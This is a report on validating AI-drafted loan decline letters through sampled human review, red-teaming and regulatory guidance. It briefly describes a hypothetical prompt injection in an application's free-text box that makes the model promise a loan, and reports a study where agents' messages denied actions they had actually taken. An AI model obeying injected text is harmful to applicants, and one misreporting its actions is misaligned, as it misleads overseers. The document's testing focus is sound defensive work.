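# Validating open-ended language model output with sampled human review and adversarial testing

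## Why open-ended output needs a different kind of validation

A language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, drawing each piece from probabilities it computes from the text so far. Companies use these models to draft letters, summaries and advice, and some of that text now feeds into legally regulated decisions, such as lending. Validation means gathering evidence that a system meets the requirements of one stated use. For most of the models that banks have validated over the past decades, that evidence came from comparing the output with a known answer. But most generated text is open-ended output, meaning that several different answers can be acceptable and no single reference answer settles whether the text is right. A letter, for example, can be right or wrong in many different wordings.

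### A credit score and a letter

A credit score estimates how likely an applicant is to stop repaying. Lenders can check these estimates later against actual repayments, which validators call backtesting. If a lender gave 1,000 loans to people it scored at a 5% risk of default, and 90 of them defaulted, anyone with the loan records can confirm that the model understated the risk. Backtesting has gaps, since the lender never learns how the applicants it rejected would have repaid, but it tests the model against a fixed, external standard. The model also returns the same score for the same inputs, so an independent team can rerun the calculation. *Rethinking model validation for GenAI governance*, a comment piece on Risk.net, traces two decades of bank practice to these two assumptions, that a model's output is repeatable and that there is a ground truth to test it against. The revised US guidance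 on model risk excludes generative AI, as the OCC's *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026) notes.

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) reproduces a letter that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote for a declined applicant in German Credit, a public dataset of loan applications. The letter gives a 70% likelihood of credit risk against a 25% threshold for approval and names the 48-month repayment period as the strongest driver of the denial. It also says the applicant's credit history counted in their favour and suggests asking for a smaller sum. Another letter could leave out the credit history, mention the loan amount before the repayment period, and be just as acceptable. No later event will show which letter was right, because the lender never made the loan. A reader can check the 48 months against the application, but only the scoring record can show whether the repayment period drove the decision.

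More than one list of reasons can be correct. Official US commentary describes two example methods for picking the main reasons, according to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026). A lender may pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. The two methods can produce different lists for the same person.

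The text also changes from run to run. Most models have a temperature setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each piece of text, but output can vary even at temperature zero. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) cites an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab in which a large model at temperature zero produced 80 different texts in 1,000 identical runs, because the way a server batches requests slightly alters the arithmetic. The same paper found full consistency in two much smaller models, though with only 16 runs per condition. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that, above temperature zero, such numerical differences matter mainly where the model gives a piece of text a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, which means the choice was already open.

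Open-ended output can still be measured when it varies between runs. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) ran GPT-5, which does not let users set the temperature, three times on the same task. The share of successful outputs stayed close to 96% in each run, even though the outputs could differ. This is only one task and three runs, but it illustrates why validators of open-ended output measure rates rather than single texts. Consistency alone would not be enough, because a perfectly repeatable system can put the same false reason into every letter.

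An average can also hide a serious failure. Informa Connect's *How to validate AI outputs without a right answer?* (2026), an article for bank risk managers, gives the example of twenty generated narratives, of which nineteen read well and one omits a party it had to name. The average quality looks fine, but the important finding is the one bad narrative.

### Validating a system for one use

Drawing on their experience of validating language model applications at financial institutions, Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026) argue in *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* that a lender buying access to a well-known model should not rely on its published test scores. A benchmark (a fixed public set of test questions) covers known kinds of task, while the lender needs to know how the model performs with the lender's own documents, customers and rules. Evidence that a system works for one use also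 does not automatically apply to another. For example, a system good enough to help staff search internal policies may not be good enough to write to customers.

The customer also never deals with the model alone. The system includes a prompt (the standing instructions), a retrieval step that fetches relevant documents, filters that block unsuitable text, and perhaps a member of staff who approves the result. If the retrieval step fetches last year's lending policy, even an excellent model will write a fluent letter containing false information.

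Payzun and colleagues argue for their position without measurements. *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) tested a similar one by running four models on 156 customer cases in a simulated bank, with each model in five set-ups that differed only in the surrounding software. One model handled 93.6% of cases correctly when a second copy of it checked every action and message, and 82.1% when it had to search for the bank's rules instead of having them in its prompt. Another model's best and worst set-ups differed by only 1.9 percentage points. The difference in effect between models fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07), and the models were of moderate size. The first model's 11.5-point gap therefore can't be used to predict the gap for another system, but it is a good reason to test the system one intends to run.

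In an analysis he labels exploratory, Huyut also found that in 26% of the rule violations in his experiment, the customer received a message denying the action the system had just taken. Someone reading only the messages would have recorded these cases as correct refusals. A person checking decline letters has the same problem unless they can also see the decision record, since a false reason can be well written.

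### The example: 40,000 decline letters

A hypothetical lender declines 40,000 loan applications a year and has to tell each applicant why. A conventional scoring model and the lender's credit rules make each decision and leave a record of the factors behind it. A language model then drafts the letter from that record, with the help of a prompt, retrieved passages of lending policy and a filter. About 32,000 of the letters concern standard cases, and 8,000 concern complex ones, such as joint applications or files with several overlapping grounds for refusal. The lender expects more trouble with the complex cases, so it treats the two groups as separate strata, which are groups of outputs that validators sample separately because they differ in risk or kind.

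Reviewers, the people who judge outputs for the validation, look for material errors, meaning defects serious enough to count against the system. For this lender there are three:

- **A false reason.** The letter attributes the decline to something in the applicant's file that did not cause it, or gets the fact itself wrong. An example is low income, when income counted in the applicant's favour.
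- **A missing reason.** One of the principal grounds in the decision record does not appear in the letter.
- **An invented reason.** The letter contains a ground with no basis in the file at all, such as a missed payment that never happened.

The list follows the US rule that the reasons a lender discloses must relate to factors it actually scored and must include every principal reason. Stiff phrasing, oddly ordered paragraphs and spelling mistakes may annoy the lender, but they are not material errors.

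Some defects are hard to classify under this definition. Suppose an applicant had too much debt and too short a job history, and either alone was enough for denial. A letter could name both reasons correctly and then advise the applicant to pay down the debt and reapply. As *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) points out, fixing one cited reason changes nothing when another leads to denial independently. The applicant follows the advice and is refused again, even though the letter contains no false, missing or invented reason. The lender can decide to count bad advice as a defect too, but it has to decide before anyone starts reading, so that every letter is judged by the same definition.

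### Estimating a failure rate and searching for failures

The lender can find out how often the system makes a material error in ordinary use by having reviewers read a random sample of its letters. It needs a deliberate search, known as red-teaming, to find out whether anyone can make the system fail and how badly. In red-teaming, people or programs look for inputs that break the system.

The distinction is older than language models. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) contrasts "operational testing", in which testers run software on the same mix of inputs it will meet in service and wait for failures, with "debug testing", in which they look for failures in order to remove them. Operational testing gives a defensible estimate of reliability if the mix of inputs is truly representative. Debug testing may find more faults, but it gives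 no such estimate and can waste repair work on faults that almost never occur in service. The paper describes some cases in which operational testing left the software more reliable and others in which debug testing did. Its mathematics assumes that a program always returns the same result for the same input, so it does not carry over to language models unchanged. The paper also ranks faults only by how often they cause failures, whereas a lender must also consider how much harm each failure does.

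A random sample can easily miss rare faults. Suppose the free-text box in one application in 10,000 contains a sentence that the language model follows as an instruction, and the resulting letter promises the applicant a loan. That makes four such letters a year, and a random sample of 200 letters has about a 2% chance of including any of them. A tester who thinks of typing instructions into the box may find the fault in an afternoon.

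But the tester has not learned how common the fault is. If testers write 50 hostile applications and 20 of them produce a material error, the 40% error rate describes only those 50, which the testers chose because they were likely to cause errors. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares such figures to survival rates in a clinical trial. A trial's survival rate supports a claim about patients in general only if the researchers can say which wider population it estimates. For attacks, this means specifying which attacks the rate is meant to cover and what counts as success. In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reports results on conversations selected for their difficulty and similarly warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic".

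Huyut's scores also depended on the choice of cases. In his first pilot, which used a shorter rulebook and simpler requests, every set-up scored between 97.3% and 100%. After he made the tasks more realistic, the averages for the five set-ups ranged from 87.3% to 92.1%.

A search that finds no failures also doesn't measure how often the system fails in ordinary use. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) explains that the distribution of test inputs can differ from the distribution of inputs in service, so the failures may all lie among inputs that the test almost never includes but that occur constantly in daily use. Without some assumption linking the two distributions, zero failures in the test puts no upper limit on the failure rate in service. The reason to draw letters at random from real traffic is that doing so supplies this link by construction. The *International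 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that a red team's membership and instructions can significantly change what it finds, so an empty result may reflect the team as much as the system.

There is some direct evidence that representative inputs predict rates of unwanted behaviour better than hard ones. Before releasing a new model, OpenAI replays past conversations with it to see how often unwanted behaviour appears. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that this method predicted the rates later seen in use more accurately than tests on challenging prompts did, in all four comparisons where the rate had changed by a factor of more than 1.5. The evidence is thin, since it consists of four comparisons by a developer on its own models, but it agrees with the theory. OpenAI presents the method as a complement to red-teaming.

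### From a sample to all the letters

The population is everything the lender wants to draw a conclusion about, here the 40,000 letters of one year. The sampling frame is the list from which the lender draws letters for review. Ideally it contains every letter exactly once, but a log may lack the letters that staff rewrote by hand, and a sample drawn from that log cannot include them. A simple random sample gives every letter on the list the same chance of selection, so nobody's hunch about which letters look interesting can bias the result.

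Say that reviewers read 200 letters drawn this way and find material errors in 10. The estimated error rate is 5%. Another 200 letters would probably have given a slightly different figure, and the standard error measures the typical size of that chance variation. For a proportion *p* in a sample of *n* letters it is roughly

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.05 × 0.95 / 200) ≈ 0.015,

or 1.5 percentage points. Because *n* stands under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many letters.

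The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors (more exactly 1.96) either side of the 5% estimate, from roughly 2% to 8%. For the year's 40,000 letters, that means roughly 800 to 3,200 with a material error. The 95% means that if the lender repeated the exercise many times with fresh samples, about 95 in 100 of the resulting intervals would contain the true rate. The 200 letters would include only about 40 complex ones, too few for a precise estimate of the error rate in the stratum that worries the lender most.

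This simple recipe becomes unreliable when errors are few. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an older model, which failed on 4 of 328 test prompts. The exact method gives an interval of 0.33% to 3.09%, while the simple recipe gives about 0.03% to 2.4%, which is too low at both ends.

The same case shows how easy it is to count the wrong thing. Anthropic's testers collected five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the 4 is a number of prompts. Users receive responses, and the share of responses that were harmful can't be calculated from the published figures. The lender would make the same mistake if it generated five drafts per applicant and counted the applicants with at least one bad draft, because each applicant receives only one letter.

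*EnterpriseVal* (2026) describes a trial of generative AI at a large global bank. The AI's tasks included drafting credit memos, which people then graded. The paper acknowledges that the pilot did not record sample sizes, confidence intervals, or how far the graders agreed. Without the sample size, a reader cannot tell whether a reported 5% is based on 20 memos or 2,000.

A confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error. If reviewers miss a third of the material errors, they will measure an error rate of about 5% in 200 letters whose true rate is 7.5%. Reviewing 2,000 letters would narrow the interval, but the measured rate would still be about 5%.

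## What regulators ask to see

Few laws tell a lender how to test a system that writes letters. The binding rules mostly require that applicants receive true and specific reasons, whatever software drafted them. Most texts that discuss testing methods are guidance, which supervisors may use when examining a bank but can't enforce as law. The main exception is the European Union's AI Act, whose testing duties for credit systems start in December 2027.

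### The duty to give true reasons

Regulation B, the US federal rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, covers banks and other lenders. A lender generally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it declines, it must either give its reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. The reasons must be specific. Regulation B expressly prohibits telling applicants only that they fell short of the lender's internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

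Reviewers of decline letters need to know that the official commentary on the regulation requires a lender to disclose the actual reason, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant may not see why it matters. The commentary sets no maximum number of reasons, but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

It also covers lenders that decide in two stages. If an applicant passes the scoring model but an underwriter then declines the application because of unstable income, the letter has to give the underwriter's reasons. A letter drafted from the scoring record would give the wrong reasons, even if every fact in it were correct. If the score falls in a middle band and the underwriter decides from there, the letter must give reasons from both stages. The decision record the lender's reviewers use therefore has to show whether the scoring model, the credit rules or both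 caused each decline.

Regulation B has no permitted error rate. If 5% of the 40,000 letters contain a material error, about 2,000 applicants a year receive a notice that may break the rule. The regulation excuses inadvertent errors, meaning mechanical, electronic or clerical mistakes that the lender can show were unintentional and happened despite procedures reasonably designed to prevent them. Records of careful testing would help show that the procedures were reasonable. But it is doubtful whether a reason invented by a language model counts as that kind of mistake, and a lender that had measured a 5% error rate and kept sending the letters would struggle to call the errors inadvertent.

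The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers Regulation B, applied these duties to algorithms in two circulars. Circular 2022-03 rejected the excuse that a model is too complex for the lender to identify the reasons for its decision. Circular 2023-03 warned lenders against picking the nearest reason from the bureau's sample form when it was not the real one. In May 2025 the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents, so a lender should check the current status of any circular before relying on it. The duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from the regulation and its commentary, which the withdrawal did not repeal.

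### The April 2026 guidance on models

From 2011, US banks validated their models under a supervisory letter known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The Federal Reserve issued the guidance as SR 26-2, and the OCC issued the same text as Bulletin 2026-13. The OCC also rescinded its 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models.

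The new guidance divides validation into three parts. Validators first assess conceptual soundness by examining whether the model's design, assumptions and data make sense. They also compare its output with what later happened, which is called outcomes analysis. Ongoing monitoring shows whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change. The agencies also want "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing in the bank to get changes made.

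All of this suits the lender's scoring model, which the guidance still covers. The agencies excluded generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions, such as making payments, on their own) because both are new and changing quickly. A letter-drafting system would have fit poorly anyway, since the guidance defines a model as something that turns input data into quantitative estimates. Banks therefore have no interagency guidance on validating the letters that explain why applicants were declined.

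Even for scoring models, the guidance has limited force. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and they state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". In a footnote, they reserve the power to act against violations of law, and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

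On 4 November 2026, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (Bulletin 2026-54) introduced a framework for examining banks' use of generative and agentic AI. Following an executive order, the federal government now uses "super intelligence" for everything it used to call artificial intelligence, so the term also covers tools that draft decline letters.

The framework's main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, while technical sophistication matters less. The OCC points out that a simple program with authority to start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

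Examiners can use four illustrative tiers to apply this principle. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists seven factors behind them:

- the consequences of the decision
- whether anyone can reverse it
- the effect on customers or on finances
- the system's autonomy
- the sensitivity of its data
- whether the bank can explain the output
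- where the system came from, such as an outside vendor

The OCC's tiers run from Tier 1, the most critical, to Tier 4, the least. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes Tier 4 as covering uses under human control that expose no customer or financial data. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the OCC puts real-time credit decisions in Tier 1, and AI-assisted underwriting and customer communications initiated by an agent in Tier 2. According to the same article, the explainability factor covers whether the bank can trace an output to a rationale good enough to meet legal duties such as adverse action notices (decline letters).

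The lender's drafting system is closest to the Tier 2 example if letters go out automatically. It doesn't make the credit decision, which is an argument against Tier 1, but any false reason it gives would reach a customer and concern a legal right. Having staff approve each letter might justify a lower tier, but with 40,000 letters over about 250 working days, they would have to approve about 160 a day, and an examiner could reasonably ask how closely they read them. The OCC attaches no fixed set of controls to any tier, according to an article in the National Law Review.

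The framework groups sixteen components under six pillars, of which assurance is the most relevant to validation. The OCC describes assurance as evidence that controls "continue to operate effectively". It covers testing, documentation, vendor risk, and internal audit with independent challenge. The National Law Review article lists adversarial, subjective, red-team and LLM-as-a-judge testing among the types of testing. "Subjective" presumably means that people judge the output, while an LLM judge is a language model that rates another system's text. The lender's evidence could consist of reviewers' ratings of sampled letters, the results of attacks on the system, and a comparison of the LLM judge's ratings with the reviewers' ratings.

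The OCC suggests that banks could define a system's permitted use "in terms that can be tested rather than as a general capability description" (quoted in Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"*, 2026). For example, reviewers and attackers can check whether a system "names every principal ground in the decision record and never offers credit", whereas "writes clear letters to customers" is too vague to test.

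Steptoe also highlights the framework's warning that validating once may not be enough when outputs vary or when prompts and vendors' models change. If the vendor replaces the model in June, the lender can learn little about the new model's letters from reviews of letters from March. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) adds that monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. The lender would therefore use a random sample to estimate average performance and red-teaming to look for the rare events.

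The framework also covers what happens after a failure. Legal 500 reports that a bank may identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each person and have someone independently verify that the remedy is complete. A sample can't identify everyone affected. The lender may estimate from 200 letters that 5% of all its letters are wrong, but it won't know which of the roughly 2,000 applicants to write to. It would have to search the full set, for instance by comparing the reasons in every letter with the stored decision record. It can do this only if it kept those records, along with the prompt and policy passages behind each letter.

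The OCC says its AI examiner framework creates no new supervisory expectations, enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements, and that it doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. According to Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026), departing from the framework is not in itself grounds for a "matter requiring attention", a formal demand that a bank fix a problem. Examiners may still refer to the framework when they visit. It applies only to institutions that the OCC supervises, and state bank supervisors published their own AI examination framework in September 2026.

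### Whether banks still have to validate these systems

The April exclusion started an argument about whether banks may skip formal validation of generative AI. The argument that they may is based on the plain text. The agencies excluded these systems from the guidance, which was not enforceable anyway, and the November framework disclaimed any new requirements. No federal bank regulator has therefore required banks to have an independent team validate a letter-drafting system before using it. There is also a sensible policy argument for leaving banks this freedom. Decline letters have no later outcome to analyse, so a validation procedure designed for credit scores could create a lot of paperwork without producing much evidence.

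In the footnote that contains the exclusion, the agencies also write that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should determine the controls for any tool the guidance doesn't cover. In November the OCC suggested that higher-consequence uses may warrant "more independent validation". Morrison Foerster also reports that some model risk principles may be instructive for validating these systems, with their scope and frequency adapted to the use. Regulation B applies regardless, so a bank whose letters turn out to be false has broken a consumer protection rule even if no validation rule required it to test them. If it never tested them, it also has little to show that it took care.

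The exclusion seems to free banks from a particular form of validation. A bank can choose its own method, and an examiner would have no basis for objecting only because that method departed from SR 26-2. But the exclusion does not permit a bank to use an untested system for a legally required notice. Banks have to work out for themselves what adequate testing looks like, and *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, criticised the April guidance for this. The November framework answers some of that criticism by naming types of tests, but it doesn't give banks a definitive standard to meet. In April the agencies also announced plans for a public request for information on banks' use of AI, which suggests that they did not regard the matter as settled.

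### The European Union's AI Act

The EU goes further and requires testing by law. Its AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, apart from those used to detect financial fraud. Article 9(8) requires providers to test high-risk systems before putting them on the market or into service, "against prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to the intended purpose. A lender that builds its own system can be a provider, because the term covers anyone who develops a system, or has one developed, and supplies or uses it under their own name.

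For decline letters, the metric could be the share with a material error. The threshold is harder to interpret, because the Act doesn't define "probabilistic". Suppose the lender sets a ceiling of 6% and then finds 10 such letters in a sample of 200. If the ceiling applies to the estimate, the system passes at 5%. If the lender must be statistically confident that the true rate is below 6%, the system fails, since the 95% confidence interval reaches roughly 8%. Both readings fit the wording, so it is safest for the lender to record its interpretation along with the ceiling before anyone reviews a letter. Otherwise it could choose whichever reading lets the system pass.

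Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and providers must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The article also calls for measures, where appropriate, against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". Instructions typed into an application's free-text box fit that description well. Article 15 doesn't mention red-teaming, but a provider would probably have to try such inputs to show that a system resists them.

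It is less clear whether these articles cover the letters. The scoring model is clearly high-risk, but a separate tool that only puts a finished decision into words may not be, because it doesn't evaluate anyone's creditworthiness. If the lender builds scoring and drafting as one system, the case for including the letters is much stronger. The lender has some time to settle this. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

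Article 55 of the Act, which already applies, explicitly requires adversarial testing, but only from developers of the largest general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers must document the testing and use it to identify and reduce systemic risks, meaning harms on the scale of a whole market or society. A lender that buys access to such a model doesn't take on this duty, but the developer's tests and published benchmark scores can't replace tests of the lender's own letters.

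### Expert review in insurance, and the missing numbers

US insurance supervisors have come closer to describing human review as a method of validation. In December 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which state regulators coordinate, adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI. The bulletin lists measuring a system's performance against expert review as one way to validate the system. States decide whether to issue the bulletin, which mainly explains how existing insurance law applies to AI and what information regulators may request in an examination. It does not apply to the lender, but it is a useful precedent for treating expert judgement as evidence.

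None of these texts sets a required sample size, a maximum rate of material errors or a minimum level of agreement between reviewers. The AI Act comes closest because it requires a threshold, but it lets the provider choose the number. A lender that reads 200 letters therefore has to explain why 200 was enough for the conclusion it drew.

| Who asks | For what evidence | With what force |
|---|---|---|
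| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, Regulation B | Specific and accurate principal reasons for each decline; no test method prescribed | Binding on US lenders |
| Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC, April 2026 guidance | Conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and monitoring for traditional models; generative AI out of scope | Guidance, not enforceable |
| OCC, November 2026 framework | Evidence that controls work, including adversarial, subjective, red-team and automated-judge testing | Resource for examiners; no new requirements |
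| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Tests against metrics and thresholds set beforehand; accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Binding for high-risk systems; from 2 December 2027 for credit scoring |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Documented adversarial testing for systemic risks | Binding on developers of the largest general-purpose models |
| US state insurance regulators, model bulletin | Validation and testing, which can include comparison with expert review | Guidance in states that issue it |

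## Deciding what reviewers judge and preparing them

The same letters can produce very different error rates, depending on what reviewers count, how they record it and how many defects they overlook. The lender should settle these questions and define a material error before it samples any letters.

### The unit of review

A reported error rate means little without its unit of review, which is the thing that receives a verdict. Suppose a decline letter makes ten claims about an applicant and one of them is false. It is correct to report an error rate of 10% if the unit is the claim, or 100% if the unit is the letter, because the applicant received a notice containing a false statement.

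A small error rate per claim can produce a much larger error rate per letter. If each of a letter's ten claims had an independent 1% chance of being false, about 9.6% of letters (1 − 0.99¹⁰) would contain at least one false claim. Real errors tend to cluster, since one misread record can make several sentences false, so the true share would probably be lower, but it can't be calculated from the claim rate alone.

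The error rate can look very different depending on whether reviewers judge sentences or whole documents. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) evaluated notes that GPT-4 wrote from transcripts of medical consultations, most of them staged. Two doctors from a pool of 50 checked each note. They marked every sentence in the note that the transcript didn't support (a hallucination) and every clinically relevant sentence in the transcript that the note left out (an omission). A senior clinician settled disagreements. Of 12,999 note sentences, 191 (1.47%) contained hallucinations. The paper gives no rate per note, but those 191 sentences could have been spread across as many as 42% of the 450 notes.

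The omission rate of 3.45% has a different denominator, the 49,590 transcript sentences, many of which nobody would want in a note. The doctors found 1,712 omissions, almost four per note. That is nine times the number of hallucinations, although the percentages make omissions look only about twice as common.

The 1.47% figure also pools 18 experiments, most of which tested a different prompt or workflow. One workflow, which extracted a list of facts before writing the note, produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. The figure doesn't describe any single system a clinic might use. It is also the lowest hallucination rate in the literature on medical summaries, where reported rates run up to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies. Some of that spread may come from differences in what the researchers counted.

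Reviewers can also mark the exact words that are wrong and classify the error, which *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) calls span annotation. Developers then know what to fix, but people often disagree about where an error starts and ends. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), the overlap between rounds of human marking was at most 0.51, where 1 means identical markings. For a chatbot, reviewers may have to judge the whole conversation, because an answer that looks harmless alone can be harmful given what the user wrote earlier.

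Each of the lender's applicants receives one letter, so the letter is the right unit for measuring the error rate. Reviewers can still check each reason in the letter and record any that fail, to help whoever has to repair the system.

### Scores, comparisons and checklists

If reviewers pass or fail each letter, their verdicts give an error rate with a confidence interval, but a letter with one false reason counts the same as a letter with four.

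Graded scores keep that information, but people usually report them as averages. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, reviewers rated notes from 1 to 5. The average completeness scores seemed close, at 4.00 for generated notes and 4.16 for physicians' notes, but 8% of the ratings for generated notes were a 2, compared with 2% for physicians' notes. A hospital also can't determine from an average whether a note rated 3 is safe to use.

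Reviewers can instead compare two outputs and choose the better one, which may be easier than giving a score. A standard way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each output a score θ and sets the probability that reviewers prefer output A to output B at

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_A − θ_B))).

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both does not change the result. A comparison can therefore show which letter is better but not whether either is fit to send, because two excellent letters can produce the same data as two terrible ones.

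*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem with search results. Comparisons by a language model ranked the documents for one query in fine detail, but scores from different queries had no common scale. Adding five yes/no criteria as a fixed standard for all queries raised the correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade from 0.538 to 0.795. The lender could use comparisons to choose between two prompts, but would still need a fixed standard to decide whether to release the winner.

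A checklist supplies such a standard by splitting the judgement into separate criteria. The best-known example is OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), a set of 5,000 health conversations for which 262 physicians wrote criteria. The physicians came from 60 countries (*Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain*, 2025). Each criterion states one expectation of a good answer, such as referring an urgent case onwards. A grader marks it as met or not met (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, so an answer can lose points for doing something harmful.

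OpenAI also collected data on whether physicians agree when they apply the criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed these 60,896 verdicts, which 186 physicians gave on 34 widely shared criteria. Most cases, each consisting of one answer and one criterion, had two graders. The physicians agreed on 77.5% of cases, but 77% of all verdicts were "met", so two physicians who gave verdicts at random in that proportion would agree about 65% of the time. Agreement coefficients correct for this. Borgohain and Mariathas also quote OpenAI's own range for agreement between physicians, 55% to 75%, which probably comes from a measure that gives the rarer "not met" verdicts equal weight.

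### What a checklist can miss

Even if every physician applied the criteria identically, a dangerous answer could still pass the checklist. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted one error in each of several model-written answers to questions from three medical benchmarks, then had a language model score the original and altered versions against the benchmark's criteria. The most common result was a tie. On HealthBench, the original answer beat the altered one with a probability of 0.599, counting ties as half, where 0.5 is chance. On HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark with only about two criteria per question, the result was barely better than chance.

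Twelve clinical reviewers assessed 117 of the altered answers, with two reviewers per answer, and in 80.3% of their reviews they judged that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment. Wrong doses and numerical thresholds were among the errors the reviewers agreed on most and the criteria caught least often. The people who wrote the criteria had not anticipated those mistakes. The graders were language models, but a person who only ticked the listed criteria would also have had nowhere to record a wrong dose.

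Other researchers have questioned the criteria themselves. *GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench's physicians assigned points without explaining why one item matters more than another, though it also promotes a rival method that generates criteria from medical guidelines. *Position* (2026), a paper on medical AI and treatment outcomes, used a language model and some manual checks to compare the criteria in HealthBench Professional with published guidelines. It found that guidelines supported 881 of 985 clinical criteria (89%) and contradicted 28, so a few criteria would have penalised a model for following the guidelines.

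Criteria can also be too strict. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, wrote 30 yes/no criteria for each of 2,500 Chinese medical cases. Physicians' answers to 285 of the cases met only 10.2 criteria on average. The lender should try its rubric on letters that experienced staff wrote. If half of those fail, either the rubric is unreasonable or the letters were worse than anyone thought, and the lender needs to find out which before it blames the model.

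### Severity

Asgari and colleagues called an error major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. By that definition, 44% of hallucinations and 16.7% of omissions were major. But omissions were much more common, so major omissions still outnumbered major hallucinations by 286 to 84. The researchers then rated the possible harm on five levels, from minor to catastrophic, and combined that rating with the error's likelihood, a method they took from medical device safety.

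Without severity classes, an average over criteria can hide a disqualifying error, just as an average over many outputs can. A decline letter that cites a missed payment that never happened might satisfy nine of ten equally weighted criteria and score 90%. *WHBench* (2026), a benchmark on women's health, addresses this by deducting five points for failing a safety criterion and only one for failing a formatting criterion. Weights help, but many small merits can still outweigh one serious fault. A legal notice should fail if it contains a single material error, because clear and polite writing doesn't compensate for a false reason.

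The definition of a serious error also needs care. Farrow and colleagues' reviewers agreed on whether the error would change diagnosis or treatment in only 69.2% of the altered answers. Much of the disagreement concerned errors like invented evidence, which can make a reader trust an answer more without changing the treatment it recommends. Excluding the four most disputed types of error raised agreement to 84%. The lender would have similar trouble if it defined a material error as one that changes what the applicant does next, because reviewers would have to guess how each applicant would react. Reviewers could much more easily check whether a reason matches the decision record.

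### A rubric for the decline letters

Two reviewers could interpret the criterion "The letter explains the decision accurately" quite differently. Reviewers are also more likely to fall back on their overall impression when criteria are vague, as *ExecRubrics* (2026) notes from earlier research on assessment. A better rubric directs them to compare specific things. The lender's reviewers would need the letter, the application and the full decision record, including any reasons an underwriter added.

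| Step | What the reviewer does | What the reviewer records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Underlines every reason the letter gives for the decline and looks for each one in the record and the application | *False reason* if it did not cause the decline or the letter gets the fact wrong; *invented reason* if nothing in the file supports it |
| 2 | Lists the principal grounds in the decision record and looks for each one in the letter | *Missing reason* if a ground is absent, or so vague that the applicant could not identify it |
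| 3 | Gives a verdict on the letter | *Fail* if steps 1 and 2 produced even one material error, otherwise *pass* |
| 4 | Notes bad advice, confusing wording or spelling mistakes | A comment, which does not affect the verdict |
| 5 | Stops if the record is incomplete or contradicts itself | *Cannot decide*, with a note of what is missing, for a senior reviewer |

Reviewers have to check the reasons in the letter against the record to find any that are false or invented. They also have to work from the record back to the letter, because otherwise they won't notice missing reasons.

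The rubric also needs examples. Suppose the record shows that debt payments took 52% of the applicant's income, above the lender's 45% limit. "Your debts are too high for your income" passes. "Your income is too low" fails if the applicant's income met the lender's minimum, even though a higher income would have improved the ratio. "Your overall financial profile" counts as a missing reason. The lender should also report how many letters ended up as "cannot decide", since excluding them could remove many of the hardest cases from the results.

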